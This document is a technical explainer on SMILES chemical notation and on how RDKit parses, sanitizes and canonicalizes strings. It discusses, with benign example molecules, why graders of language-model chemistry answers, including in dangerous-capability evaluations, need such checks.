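# Validating and canonicalizing SMILES strings written by language models

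## What a SMILES string is and why graders check it

SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) is a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`. Chemists use SMILES to store structures in databases and pass them between programs, and language models can read and write it because it is plain text. A software library called a toolkit, most often RDKit, can turn a string from a model's answer into a molecular graph, which represents the molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Validating a string means testing whether a toolkit accepts it as a possible molecule. Canonicalizing it means having the toolkit rewrite it in the one form that toolkit always gives that molecule, so that a program can compare two strings character by character. Graders of chemistry answers rely on both operations, including in tests of whether a language model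 could help someone make a chemical weapon.

David Weininger created the notation in 1986 at a US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory, and Daylight Chemical Information Systems, which he co-founded, developed it further. O'Boyle (2012) explains in *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* that nobody published a formal specification, and that programs came to handle the ambiguities differently. In 2007 Craig James, formerly of Daylight, started OpenSMILES, a community effort to write a specification. *Making the Case* (2007) announced a draft for public review that November.

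### Reading a string

Ethanol is written `CCO` in SMILES, which needs only two of the rules in Daylight's *Theory Manual* (2011). Each element symbol stands for an atom, and neighbouring atoms share a single bond unless the string shows otherwise. So `CCO` is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. The string leaves out the hydrogens because the toolkit fills them in. Carbon normally forms four bonds and oxygen two. The first carbon has one bond in the string, so it gets three hydrogens. The second carbon gets two and the oxygen gets one, which makes CH3-CH2-OH. Hydrogens can be left out this way for ten common elements: boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus, sulfur, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine.

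Moving the oxygen in `CCO` (ethanol) one place to the left gives `COC`, which looks just as plausible but is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature with the same atoms as ethanol. `OCC` and `C(O)C` are both ethanol, since a writer may start from any atom. Anyone who compares only the characters can therefore accept a similar string for the wrong molecule or reject a correct string written in a different order.

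The SMILES string for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is `CC(=O)O`. The `=` marks a double bond (`#` marks a triple one), and parentheses enclose a branch attached to the atom on their left. The second carbon therefore has a double bond to one oxygen and single bonds to the other oxygen and the first carbon. The double bond counts as two, so the total is four and the carbon has no room for hydrogen. The last oxygen has only one bond in the string, so it gets one hydrogen. If a writer drops the `=`, the result, `CC(O)O`, is still a well-formed string, but the toolkit fills the open positions with hydrogen and builds 1,1-ethanediol, a different compound. Leaving hydrogens implied keeps SMILES short, but it also means that some mistakes that would otherwise cause an error go undetected.

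For a ring, the writer cuts one bond and puts the same digit after the two atoms at the cut. Cyclohexane, six carbons in a ring, is `C1CCCCC1`. Benzene is also a ring of six carbons, but it is aromatic, which means roughly that some of its bonding electrons spread around the whole ring. SMILES shows this with lower-case letters: `c1ccccc1`. Benzene has one hydrogen on each carbon instead of cyclohexane's two, so changing the case removes six hydrogens. A writer may also write benzene with alternating double bonds, as `C1=CC=CC=C1`, which Daylight's software converts to the aromatic form. The software also flags `c1cccc1`, a lower-case ring of five carbons, as impossible, because single and double bonds cannot alternate around five carbons without leaving one carbon over.

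Lower-case letters have also confused programmers. *SMILES to become an Open Standard* (2007), a blog post about James's proposal, reports that an open-source toolkit, the Chemistry Development Kit, used them for some years to mark a type of bonding called sp2 hybridization, while other people took them to mean aromaticity. Daylight warns that its aromaticity rules are only for representing structures and imply nothing about how a compound reacts.

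Inside square brackets, the writer must state every hydrogen and charge. Anything left out counts as zero, so `C` is methane but `[C]` is a bare carbon atom. Acetate, the ion that acetic acid forms when it loses a hydrogen ion, is `CC(=O)[O-]`. A full stop separates parts that are not bonded to each other, so sodium acetate is `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]`.

The last set of marks describes arrangement in space. The central carbon of alanine, an amino acid, has four different neighbours (a nitrogen, a hydrogen, a methyl group and an acid group), which can sit around it in two ways that are mirror images of each other. L-alanine, the form in proteins, is `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`. The `@@` means that, viewed from the nitrogen towards the central carbon, the other three neighbours run clockwise in the order they are written. A single `@` means anticlockwise, so `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` is D-alanine. Because the mark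 depends on the order of the neighbours, L-alanine can also be written with a single `@` if the last two groups are swapped, as in `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C`. A string with no mark, `NC(C)C(=O)O`, does not specify the arrangement. Slashes show the arrangement around double bonds, as in `C/C=C/C`, the form of 2-butene whose two ends lie on opposite sides.

### Why graders check the string

AI companies assess the chemical and biological capabilities of their models before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model above the CB-1 threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It places the model below CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic holds that judgment "with some uncertainty".

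Some of the evidence for such judgments comes from multiple-choice tests, which a program can score by comparing letters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, and acknowledges that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. A test that asks for written answers is closer to what a user would receive, but somebody has to read those answers.

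Ideally, a specialist grades the model's work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), subject experts rate each plan that a person has made with a model's help on a four-step scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it. A model exceeds the framework's threshold for scientific quality if at least 10% of the sampled conversations reach the third step, "expert-level equivalent". In a sample of 50 conversations, five such ratings are enough, so a single wrong rating can change the result. Because specialists are few and their time is expensive, evaluators often use another language model as the grader.

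In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how that substitution affects the scores. Their grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored chemical and biological answers on how far a reader could act on their content. Three specialists then scored fifty of the same answers without seeing the model's scores. On a 100-point scale, the specialists' averages were 46, 44 and 36, and the grader's was 60. It ranked the answers in roughly the specialists' order (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The gap was smallest on the answers the specialists considered most harmful, so the extra credit went mainly to weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small and by now old model, and the experiment did not isolate chemical notation, so it shows that a model grader can be too generous but not why.

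This may be partly because errors in fluent chemical writing are hard to spot without working through the structures. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls language-model graders unreliable for explanations that read well but are chemically invalid. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) describes the same weakness in models that write about molecules. Their prose is grammatical, but the atom count or the functional groups (the reactive parts of a molecule) do not match the string.

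SMILES notation itself contributes to language models' errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Molecular LLM Agents* that a SMILES string contains the molecular graph only implicitly, so a reader must reconstruct branches, rings and stereochemistry from the sequence. The two digits that close a ring may be far apart in the string. A language model also receives the string as tokens, the chunks into which software cuts all its text, and a tokenizer built for ordinary language can split `Cl` or `Br` in two, though each represents a single atom.

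Guo and colleagues tested this kind of reading by asking models whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. Qwen3.5 Plus was right in 72% of cases, DeepSeek-V4 in 73% and GPT-5.2 in 91%. The models also had to write out their intermediate steps in a fixed format, and software checked those steps. Only 18% to 23% of these three models' answers passed every check. *ChemInsight* (November 2026) found that newer models still did worse at writing SMILES than at naming compounds or predicting their properties. None of these models was acting as a grader, but a grader has to do the same reading when an answer contains a SMILES string. If it skips that step, it may mistake a long row of brackets and digits for expertise.

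A toolkit reads each string by fixed rules in a fraction of a second, and the same version with the same settings gives the same result each time. But Liu and Liu (2026) note in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* that steps such as removing salts or repairing faulty strings change how many strings count as valid. They ask researchers to report the toolkit, its version and any earlier changes to the strings.

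### Four questions about one string

Software can help a grader with four separate questions:

1. Does the string parse and sanitize? Parsing reads the string by the rules of SMILES and builds the molecular graph. Sanitization is RDKit's name for the checks and adjustments that follow, such as counting the bonds at each atom.
2. Which molecule is it? The toolkit can answer with its canonical SMILES or with an InChIKey, a fixed-length code that a program computes from the structure.
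3. Is that molecule on a control list, meaning an official list of regulated or hazardous chemicals, such as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention?
4. Is it the molecule that the text names?

This order is practical because a grader can't identify or look up a molecule without a graph. Liu and Liu give `C1CC` as an example of a string that fails at the first step, because the digit opens a ring and no second digit closes it.

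Suppose someone asks a language model how to clean a camera lens, and it recommends "a few drops of ethanol (SMILES: `COC`)". RDKit parses and sanitizes the string without error, so it is valid, but the grader has to canonicalize it to identify the molecule as dimethyl ether. To check the molecule's legal status, the grader also needs a list, and the answer depends on which one. Dimethyl ether is not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a transport list of flammable gases would include it. To check the string against the name "ethanol", the grader has to convert the name into its own structure, `CCO`, and compare the two. This comparison shows that the string is wrong, while a comparison of formulas would miss the error because both compounds are C2H6O.

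*MolQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which models work out structures from experimental data, separately reports the share of strings that a toolkit can parse (the validity rate), the share with the correct formula, and the share that describe exactly the right molecule (the exact-match rate). If the solution is ethanol, the answer `COC` would count towards the first two but not the third. A model could therefore have a high validity rate and still give the wrong molecule most of the time.

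If the model had written `CCO`, the name and the string would agree, but the advice might still ruin the lens coating. None of the four checks tests whether a procedure works. A SMILES string for a compound contains no quantities, temperatures or order of steps, and Liu and Liu point out that even a valid structure may be hard for chemists to make. The checks also don't measure danger. An answer can be hazardous without containing any SMILES, a correct string may appear in any encyclopedia, and a specialist may notice and correct a wrong character. A grader has to read the rest of an answer to judge how much it would help someone.

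## Software rules: how RDKit accepts or rejects a string

RDKit first parses a SMILES string and then sanitizes the resulting graph. It needs both stages because syntax rules alone cannot limit the number of bonds at an atom. Depth-First's *SMILES Formal Grammar Revisited* (2020), a post on a chemical software blog, presents a formal grammar for SMILES and lists properties that no such grammar can check, including the number of bonds at an atom, the placement of double bonds in aromatic rings and the pairing of ring digits. Debnath, Rana and Ghosh (2025) likewise warn in *GramSeq-DTA* that a program that generates molecules from a grammar can still produce a carbon with more than four neighbours.

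### From text to graph

The parser reads the string from left to right. For each element symbol, it adds an atom to the graph and joins it to the previous atom, while keeping track of open branches and ring digits. It stops with an error if it finds a character that isn't part of the notation, or an unmatched parenthesis or ring digit. It then returns no graph, even for the part of the string that was correct.

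RDKit also reads some symbols that Daylight's SMILES lacks. The RDKit Book, the toolkit's reference manual, lists `$` for a quadruple bond, arrows for dative bonds (in which one atom supplies both electrons) and ring numbers of up to five digits. Another toolkit can reject a string that uses these extensions even if RDKit accepts it.

Some SMILES strings include hydrogens as separate atoms. By default, RDKit removes these from the graph and counts them as implicit hydrogens. For example, it turns `C1=CC=CC=C1[H]` into ordinary benzene. This test case comes from *Sanitization options and molecule parsing* (Landrum, 2025), a post by RDKit's lead developer on how the parser's settings affect each other.

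### The steps of sanitization

Sanitization is meant to ensure that a molecule is "reasonable", which the RDKit Book defines as having an "octet-complete" Lewis dot structure. This is a drawing of bonds and electrons in which each atom has a full outer shell, usually of eight electrons. The Book lists 13 sanitization steps in a fixed order. Only the valence check (which runs twice), kekulization and, rarely, ring finding can reject a molecule. The other steps label or change the molecular graph without raising an error.

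RDKit first clears any old computed values and then corrects a few groups that chemists often draw in an impossible way. Many people, for example, write the nitro group as `N(=O)=O`, with five bonds to nitrogen. RDKit rewrites it as `[N+](=O)[O-]`, with four bonds and two charges that cancel. It also rewrites a short list of other nitrogen, phosphorus and halogen groups, and turns some bonds to metals into dative bonds. A nitro group written with five bonds passes the valence check because RDKit corrects it first.

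For the valence check, RDKit adds up the bonds and hydrogens written in the string for each atom and compares the total with a table. The limit is 4 for carbon, 3 for nitrogen, 2 for oxygen and 1 for fluorine, while sulfur may have 2, 4 or 6. RDKit reports an error if the total exceeds the highest allowed value. A charged atom has the same limits as the neutral element with the same number of electrons, so a positive nitrogen may form four bonds, as carbon does. For example, choline is `C[N+](C)(C)CCO`, but the same string without the charge, `CN(C)(C)CCO`, fails. The table has no limits for iron and most other transition metals, so RDKit lets them form any number of bonds.

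Next, RDKit looks for rings. According to the documentation of MolVS, a library that standardizes structures with RDKit, this step is the slowest and fails in rare cases.

Kekulization gives each aromatic ring definite single and double bonds. The lower-case letters in `c1ccccc1` (benzene) do not show where the double bonds are, so RDKit has to pair the six carbons into three double bonds. It rejects a string if no valid pairing exists or if it finds aromatic bonds outside a ring.

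RDKit then records unpaired electrons. It doesn't add missing hydrogens to atoms in square brackets, so a forgotten hydrogen leaves an unpaired electron and makes the molecule a radical, which is usually very reactive. For example, `CCO` is ethanol, but `CC[O]` is the ethoxy radical, and RDKit accepts it. *Out of the box RDKit-valid is an imperfect metric* (2024), a post on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, BLOPIG, gives the similar example of `[CH2-]`, which RDKit accepts although the writer should have put `[CH3-]`.

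RDKit decides which rings are aromatic only after kekulization. It counts the electrons that the atoms contribute to the ring, and the total must equal 4N + 2 (2, 6, 10 and so on). Benzene has six. Cyclooctatetraene, a ring of eight carbons, has eight and does not qualify. If it is written in lower case, as `c1ccccccc1`, the eight carbons can still pair up to form double bonds, so the string passes kekulization. BLOPIG shows that RDKit then drops the aromatic label and writes the molecule as `C1=CC=CC=CC=C1`. This silent change is correct because the real molecule is buckled and not aromatic.

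After labelling the bonds and the geometry of each atom, RDKit removes stereochemical marks from atoms that cannot carry them. The parser also does some of this clean-up outside the 13 steps. In `C[C@H](F)C`, the `@` specifies an arrangement around the middle carbon, but two of its neighbours are identical methyl groups, so only one arrangement exists. Landrum shows that RDKit deletes the mark and accepts the molecule. A validity test therefore does not penalize a model for inventing this kind of stereochemistry.

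Finally, RDKit writes out the hydrogen on certain aromatic atoms, such as the nitrogen of pyrrole, and repeats the valence check. The second check catches some atoms with impossible valences that the first missed because the string marked them as aromatic.

### Six classes of error

Schoenmaker, Béquignon and colleagues (2023), in *UnCorrupt SMILES*, used RDKit's messages to sort the invalid strings from four molecule-generating programs into six classes. Each class can arise from a small slip in the string for a harmless compound:

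| Class | Failing string | Intended molecule | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `CC=(O)O` | acetic acid | the `=` is outside the parenthesis |
| Unclosed ring | `C1CCCCC` | cyclohexane | the second `1` is missing |
| Parentheses | `CC(=OO` | acetic acid | the closing parenthesis is missing |
| Duplicate bond | `C1C1` | cyclopropane, `C1CC1` | without the middle carbon, the ring digit joins two atoms that already share a bond |
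| Aromaticity | `CCo` | ethanol | the lower-case `o` is not in a ring |
| Valence | `CC(C)(C)(C)C` | neopentane, `CC(C)(C)C` | an extra methyl group gives one carbon five bonds |

RDKit's error messages can be quite precise. MITE, an enzyme database, lists one that its contributors encounter: "Explicit valence for atom # 3 C, 5, is greater than permitted". RDKit counts atoms from zero, so the fault is at the fourth atom, a carbon with five bonds.

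A string may contain several errors, but Schoenmaker and colleagues point out that RDKit reports only the first. They also note that nobody can assess the chemistry of a string with a grammar error. A string with both an unclosed ring and a five-bonded carbon counts only as an unclosed ring, so statistics based on first errors understate the number of chemical mistakes.

BLOPIG demonstrates a partial remedy, which works only for strings that parse. The user parses the string with sanitization off and then calls RDKit's `DetectChemistryProblems`, which returns a list of the valence and aromaticity problems in the graph.

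The mix of errors also depends on the model. In Schoenmaker and colleagues' tests, two recurrent neural networks made mostly chemical errors, especially in aromaticity, while a variational autoencoder (a network that generates molecules from points in a learned numerical space) made more grammar errors. Wang, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products*, trained 48 models on about a million compounds from living organisms and found that syntax errors made up around 80% of the rejections. Unclosed rings alone accounted for 45% to 48%, depending on the type of model. All of these models were built specifically to generate molecules, so the proportions may not hold for a general chatbot.

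### Pyrrole and the missing hydrogen

Pyrrole is a ring of four carbons and one nitrogen, and the nitrogen carries a hydrogen. RDKit accepts `c1cc[nH]c1` for pyrrole but rejects `c1cccn1`, which looks natural but leaves out the hydrogen.

The difference comes from how SMILES treats implied hydrogens. A toolkit fills in the hydrogens on an aromatic carbon, but Sayle, a developer of chemical software, explains that in Daylight's model an aromatic nitrogen has none unless the string specifies one. The nitrogen in `c1cccn1` therefore has two neighbours and no hydrogen, which leaves room for a double bond. The four carbons each need a double bond as well. Double bonds join atoms in pairs, so one of the five atoms is always left over and kekulization fails.

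In `c1cc[nH]c1`, the nitrogen has three single bonds, two to carbons and one to hydrogen, so it needs no double bond and the four carbons form two pairs. Pyridine, a ring of five carbons and one nitrogen, passes as `c1ccncc1` because it has six atoms to pair and no hydrogen on the nitrogen. Pyrrole also passes when written with capital letters, as `C1=CNC=C1`, because SMILES fills in the hydrogen on an unbracketed capital `N`. A model could therefore have learned the structure of pyrrole correctly and still fail the test because of the notation it uses.

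RDKit could guess the missing hydrogen in pyrrole, since the ring has only one nitrogen. In other rings, such as 4-methylimidazole, the guess would be arbitrary because either of two nitrogens can carry the hydrogen. The two forms, `Cc1cnc[nH]1` and `Cc1c[nH]cn1`, are tautomers, meaning they interconvert, but they are different molecular graphs. `Cc1cncn1` omits the hydrogen, so RDKit has no basis for choosing between them.

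Kekulization can fail even when no hydrogen is missing, as it does for 3-pyridone, written `O=c1ccc[nH]c1`. The nitrogen and the carbon attached to oxygen need no double bond within the ring. The other four carbons do, but one sits alone between those two atoms and three are in a row on the other side, so they can't all be paired. BLOPIG notes that the bonds have to change, for example to those of 3-hydroxypyridine. RDKit reports a kekulization error for both 3-pyridone and pyrrole written without its hydrogen, so a grader has to look at the ring to tell a notation error from an impossible structure.

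BLOPIG argues that this makes the validity rate a poor measure, because nitrogens with a missing hydrogen may cause many more failures than impossible atoms. This applies mainly to programs that generate atoms and bonds but leave out hydrogens and charges. A language model writes the whole string, so it is fair to count a missing `[nH]` as an error in pyrrole, or in the amino acids histidine and tryptophan, which contain the same kind of nitrogen. But a chemist who reads `c1cccn1` next to the word "pyrrole" will supply the hydrogen, so a grader who dismisses the answer as useless because RDKit rejects the string would underrate it.

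### Strings that pass by accident

RDKit accepts an empty string and returns a molecule with no atoms. None of the 13 steps in the RDKit Book tests whether a molecule has any. If a grading program extracts nothing from an answer and passes the empty result to RDKit, it will record a valid string. The script in Depth-First's *Running a SMILES Validation Benchmark* (2020) avoids this by checking for empty lines before parsing and logging them as "No_input". Counting the atoms after parsing would also work.

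Some ordinary words are also valid SMILES. RDKit reads "NO" as a nitrogen single-bonded to an oxygen and adds hydrogens to give hydroxylamine, so a model's refusal, if written "NO", can count as a valid molecule. "No" fails because the lower-case `o` is an aromatic atom outside a ring. Chemical formulas can also be misread. "CO" is the formula of carbon monoxide but the SMILES of methanol, and "CO2" fails because the 2 opens a ring that is never closed.

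RDKit can also accept a whole sentence, because it treats text after a space as the molecule's name. The RDKit Book gives the example "CO carbon monoxide", which produces methanol with the name "carbon monoxide". By the same rule, "C is the correct answer" is read as methane. If the user switches off both `parseName` and `allowCXSMILES` (which controls an extended notation after the string), RDKit rejects any extra text. A bare "C" or "NO" still passes, so a grader also needs a reliable way to find the SMILES in the answer.

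The hardest cases are implausible molecules that obey the bonding rules. RDKit accepts them because sanitization counts bonds and electrons but does not calculate strain, stability or shape. For example, `C1#CC1` is cyclopropyne, a ring of three carbons with a triple bond. It passes because each carbon has four bonds. But atoms on either side of a triple bond normally lie in a straight line with it, and the three-carbon ring bends those angles to about 60 degrees. Chemists have not isolated cyclopropyne. BLOPIG similarly notes that flat models of cyclooctatetraene pass, although the real ring is buckled. There is also no simple test for whether a chemist could make a molecule. Wang and colleagues call that question highly challenging for complex natural products, because synthesis-planning software is still unreliable for them.

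### Why toolkits and versions disagree

Toolkits disagree partly because the SMILES specification is still incomplete, as Depth-First's *18 SMILES Problems as Seen through Twitter Polls* (2022) argues. For example, the OpenSMILES specification does not unambiguously define the number of hydrogens on aromatic atoms, according to Debian's manual page for a Perl SMILES parser.

Parsers disagree even on short strings. OpenEye's *SMILES Line Notation*, the documentation for the commercial toolkit OEChem, has a historical table of how seven parsers handled 19 unusual strings, and all seven did not agree on any of them. Daylight's own software accepted five of the strings, and OEChem accepted 18. OEChem rejected only `C=(O)C`, which has the same misplaced `=` as the syntax example above and which two other parsers accepted. Only Daylight rejected `C.`, which ends in a full stop. That could matter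 if a grading program copies a SMILES string from the end of a sentence along with its punctuation.

Whether a toolkit accepts a string can also depend on which mode or parser is used. OEChem has a relaxed mode, which is the default, and a strict one. Open Babel's *SMILES format using Smiley parser (smy)* describes a parser that follows OpenSMILES strictly and gives detailed error messages, while the toolkit's standard parser is less strict. ChemAxon's *Valence Error*, the manual for its structure checker, describes an option that sets whether five-bonded nitrogen counts as an error.

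Programs can also differ, less visibly, in which rings they treat as aromatic. RDKit's default model applies the 4N + 2 rule to fused ring systems as well as to single rings. Azulene, a five-membered ring fused to a seven-membered ring, is aromatic in this model because the two rings together have ten π electrons. RDKit also offers a simple model, in which only single rings of five or six atoms can be aromatic, and its version of MDL's model, in which a five-membered ring on its own cannot be. Pyrrole, a single five-membered ring, is therefore aromatic in the default and simple models but not in MDL's. Terlouw, Vromans and Medema (2022) consider the rule unreliable for systems of several rings, so their toolkit, PIKAChU, tests each ring separately.

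The choice of aromaticity model does not affect whether RDKit accepts a string, because RDKit kekulizes the molecule before applying the model. The choice does affect which atoms RDKit writes in lower case in its output. This causes problems when another program reads that output and places the double bonds or hydrogens differently.

O'Boyle, Mayfield and Sayle (2018), in *A de facto standard or a free-for-all?*, presented a benchmark that tests whether toolkits read the same SMILES string as the same molecule. It uses 47,463 strings from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, written without aromatic letters. Each toolkit rewrites the strings in its own aromatic form, then every toolkit reads all the rewritten files and reports the number of hydrogens on each atom. If two toolkits report different numbers for the same string, they have built different molecules. NextMove Software's *Can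 we agree on the structure represented by a SMILES string?* explains that the benchmark tests reading first because nobody can tell which toolkit writes a string wrongly until the toolkits agree on what the string means.

Depth-First ran the benchmark in 2020 with a new toolkit, ChemCore. On the strings that Open Babel had written, the two programs disagreed in only five cases. ChemCore rejected three of these for a carbon with five bonds, one for a hydrogen with two and one for a magnesium with four. RDKit's current valence table rules out the carbons and the hydrogen but sets no limit on magnesium's bonds, so RDKit would agree with ChemCore on four cases and with Open Babel on one.

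The comparison with other toolkits found more kinds of disagreement. Five programs kekulized strings for which ChemCore found no valid pairing, and JChem failed on several valid strings. Indigo rejected five-bonded nitrogen, which OpenSMILES explicitly allows. Two others read and wrote contradictory marks around double bonds, which PIKAChU treats as an error. The results for the older toolkits date from 2017 and 2018, and the developers may have fixed many of these faults since. Drug-like compounds from a curated database are also easier to read than a language model's mistakes, so the low number of conflicts with Open Babel is weak evidence of how often toolkits would disagree on invalid or unusual strings.

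The same string can give a different result in a new version of RDKit. The RDKit Book gives the valence table as of release 2024.09.1. It also describes two algorithms for finding the atoms that can carry stereochemical marks. The older one is the default and misses some of these atoms, but a more accurate one is due to replace it. RDKit may then keep marks that it used to delete.

### Checking a string while the model writes it

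All the checks so far need a complete string. O'Boyle (2019) released partialsmiles, a Python library that checks unfinished ones. After each new character, it tests whether the string could still be extended into one that the library accepts. A program that generates molecules can then discard a string that fails, or choose a different character, before the string is complete.

For example, partialsmiles rejects `CC(C)(C)(` at the last parenthesis. The second carbon already has three neighbours, and the open branch will add a fourth. Because partialsmiles requires the last branch at an atom to be written without parentheses, another atom must follow and give the carbon a fifth bond. RDKit doesn't have this requirement, so it reads `CC(C)(C)(C)` as neopentane, while partialsmiles rejects it. This rule accounted for less than 1% of the rejections in each type of model that Wang and colleagues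 tested, but those strings may still have represented the correct molecule.

The library's documentation advises against using the word "valid" at all, because few people who use it define it. It recommends naming the software that accepted the strings instead, as in "95% of SMILES were accepted by the partialsmiles library".

### What a validity result has to state

Liu and Liu ask researchers to report the toolkit, its version and any earlier changes to the string. A validity result should also state the settings, the extraction method and how errors were counted. The settings can matter most. Landrum got RDKit to accept a fluorine atom with two bonds by turning sanitization off. RDKit still calculated the valences, because the stereochemical clean-up needs them, but it did not compare them with its table of allowed valences. When Landrum also turned off hydrogen removal, RDKit skipped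 the stereochemical clean-up, and the meaningless `@` stayed in the molecule.

Schrödinger's *Source code for schrodinger.livedesign.preprocessor* shows a commercial program that runs RDKit's sanitization without the initial clean-up or the valence check. That may suit software that prepares structures in its own way, but a validity rate measured with those settings would not be comparable with one measured with RDKit's defaults.

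The extraction method determines which string the toolkit parses. A report should therefore state whether the program took the SMILES from a marked field or searched the whole answer, whether it removed spaces and punctuation, and what it did when it found nothing. These details can change whether a string is accepted. For example, RDKit accepts `CCO ethanol` with its default settings, but the Perl parser in Debian cannot handle the space. The report should also state whether it counts only the first error in each string or every error the software can find.

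A pass means that a particular version of RDKit could build a graph from the string, found no atom that exceeded its valence limit, and could assign single and double bonds to every aromatic ring. The graph can then be used to identify the molecule, but it may not be the molecule the writer intended. For example, `CC[O]` passes even in an answer about ethanol. A string can also fail when the rest of the answer is correct, as `c1cccn1` does in an accurate answer about pyrrole.

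## Identity rules: canonical SMILES, InChI and InChIKey

Most molecules have many correct SMILES strings, so a grader can't identify a molecule by matching characters. *Using InChI to canonicalise SMILES* (O'Boyle, 2012) quotes the chemist Peter Murray-Rust, who wrote in 2005 that caffeine had at least nine representations on the public web.

### Two strings for one molecule

Cai, He and colleagues (2026), in *MolLangData*, trained a small language model to write a molecule's SMILES from a description in words. One description was of a benzothiazole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing sulfur and nitrogen. In the published output, the model works through the atoms one by one and arrives at `s1c(C)nc2c(O)c(OC)ccc21`. It then writes the same molecule differently in its final answer, as `COc1ccc2sc(C)nc2c1O`.

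The two fused rings have nine atoms around their outer edge and share one bond across the middle. Both strings go around the edge in the same direction, but the first starts at the sulfur and the second at the carbon with the methoxy group (an oxygen and a methyl group). The table lists the ring atoms in the order chemists number them, with each atom's position in the two strings.

| Ring atom | What it carries | First string | Second string |
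|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sulfur | nothing | `s1` (1st) | `s` (5th) |
| 2, carbon | methyl | `c(C)` (2nd) | `c(C)` (6th) |
| 3, nitrogen | nothing | `n` (3rd) | `n` (7th) |
| 3a, carbon | nothing | `c2` (4th) | `c2` (8th) |
| 4, carbon | hydroxyl | `c(O)` (5th) | `c1O` (9th) |
| 5, carbon | methoxy | `c(OC)` (6th) | `COc1` (1st) |
| 6, carbon | hydrogen | `c` (7th) | `c` (2nd) |
| 7, carbon | hydrogen | `c` (8th) | `c` (3rd) |
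| 7a, carbon | nothing | `c21` (9th) | `c2` (4th) |

In both strings, the digit 1 closes the outer edge and the digit 2 marks the shared bond between atoms 3a and 7a. The strings therefore describe the same 13 non-hydrogen atoms and the same 14 bonds. The molecule is 5-methoxy-2-methyl-1,3-benzothiazol-4-ol.

To calculate their exact-match rates, Cai and colleagues use RDKit to parse and sanitize the model's string and the reference, write each as canonical SMILES, and check whether the results are identical.

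### How a toolkit chooses one string

The simplest canonicalization method, according to Depth-First's *TUCAN Canonicalization Revisited* (2022), is to write every possible representation of a molecule and keep the one that comes first alphabetically. This soon becomes impractical, since the 13 atoms of the benzothiazole can be numbered in about 6.2 billion ways (13!).

*SMILES 2. Algorithm for Generation of Unique SMILES Notation* (Weininger, Weininger and Weininger, 1989) described a faster method with two stages. The program first numbers the atoms independently of their input order. It then starts at the lowest-numbered atom and writes the string by fixed rules.

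A simplified version is short enough to run by hand on 2-methylbutane. Its five carbons form a chain of four with a methyl group on the second. `CC(C)CC`, `CCC(C)C` and `C(C)(C)CC` are all correct strings for it.

1. **Initial labels.** Label each carbon with the number of carbons next to it. The three CH3 groups get 1, the CH2 gets 2 and the CH gets 3.
2. **Refinement.** Where atoms share a label, compare their neighbours' labels and put the atom with the lower neighbour first. One CH3 is next to the CH2 (label 2) and the other two are next to the CH (label 3), so the first CH3 moves ahead. Renumber the atoms and repeat until no more labels split.
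3. **Tie-breaking.** The two CH3 groups on the CH still share a label. Pick either one and put it first.
4. **Traversal.** Start at the lowest label and follow the bonds. At a branch, write the neighbour with the lower label first, in parentheses, and the last neighbour without them.

| Atom | Initial label | After refinement | After tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH3 next to the CH2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
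| one CH3 on the CH | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the other CH3 on the CH | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CH2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CH | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The traversal starts at the CH3 labeled 1, passes through the CH2 to the CH, and then writes the two remaining CH3 groups. All three input strings produce `CCC(C)C`. The choice in step 3 doesn't affect the result, because swapping those two CH3 groups leaves the molecule unchanged.

Tie-breaking is riskier when atoms share a label without being equivalent. Cuneane, for example, is a cage of eight carbons, each bonded to one hydrogen and three other carbons. Steps 1 and 2 give all eight the same label, although the cage has three different kinds of position. A program that broke the tie arbitrarily could start at a different kind of position each time and write different strings for the same molecule. *Atomic ring invariant and Modified CANON extended connectivity algorithm for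 symmetry perception* (Krotko, 2020) lists this arbitrary choice among the ambiguities of Weininger's algorithm and proposes adding the sizes of the rings around each atom to its label.

Real toolkits start with more detailed labels. Open Babel's *Canonical Coding Algorithm* combines seven properties of each atom, including its element, charge, number of neighbours and whether it is in a ring. If neighbouring atoms still share a label after refinement, the program tries them in every order. It turns each complete numbering into a code that also covers isotopes and stereochemistry, and keeps the numbering with the greatest code. Four tied neighbours give 24 orders, so Open Babel takes a shortcut where the central atom is not in a ring. Another program has to copy this shortcut to write the same SMILES, because it affects the final result.

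RDKit's canonicalization method comes from Schneider, Sayle and Landrum (2015), in *Get Your Atoms in Order*. It sorts the atoms and uses two extra properties to handle highly symmetrical rings and stereocentres that depend on each other. They tested it on 1.45 million compounds from ChEMBL. The tests included shuffling the input atoms, which should not change a canonical SMILES.

RDKit canonicalizes the graph after sanitization, so both ways of writing benzene, `c1ccccc1` and `C1=CC=CC=C1`, give the same canonical SMILES. They may give different ones if sanitization is turned off.

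### Why both strings need the same version

Step 2 above puts the atom with the lower neighbour first. The opposite rule would work equally well. The traversal would then start at one of the CH3 groups on the CH and give `CC(C)CC`. Both rules are canonical, but a program that compared their outputs would report two different molecules.

Canonical SMILES usually cannot be transferred from one toolkit to another, according to Open Babel. O'Boyle explains that Weininger's published procedure did not cover stereochemistry and that Daylight kept its later algorithm secret. Other developers wrote their own algorithms.

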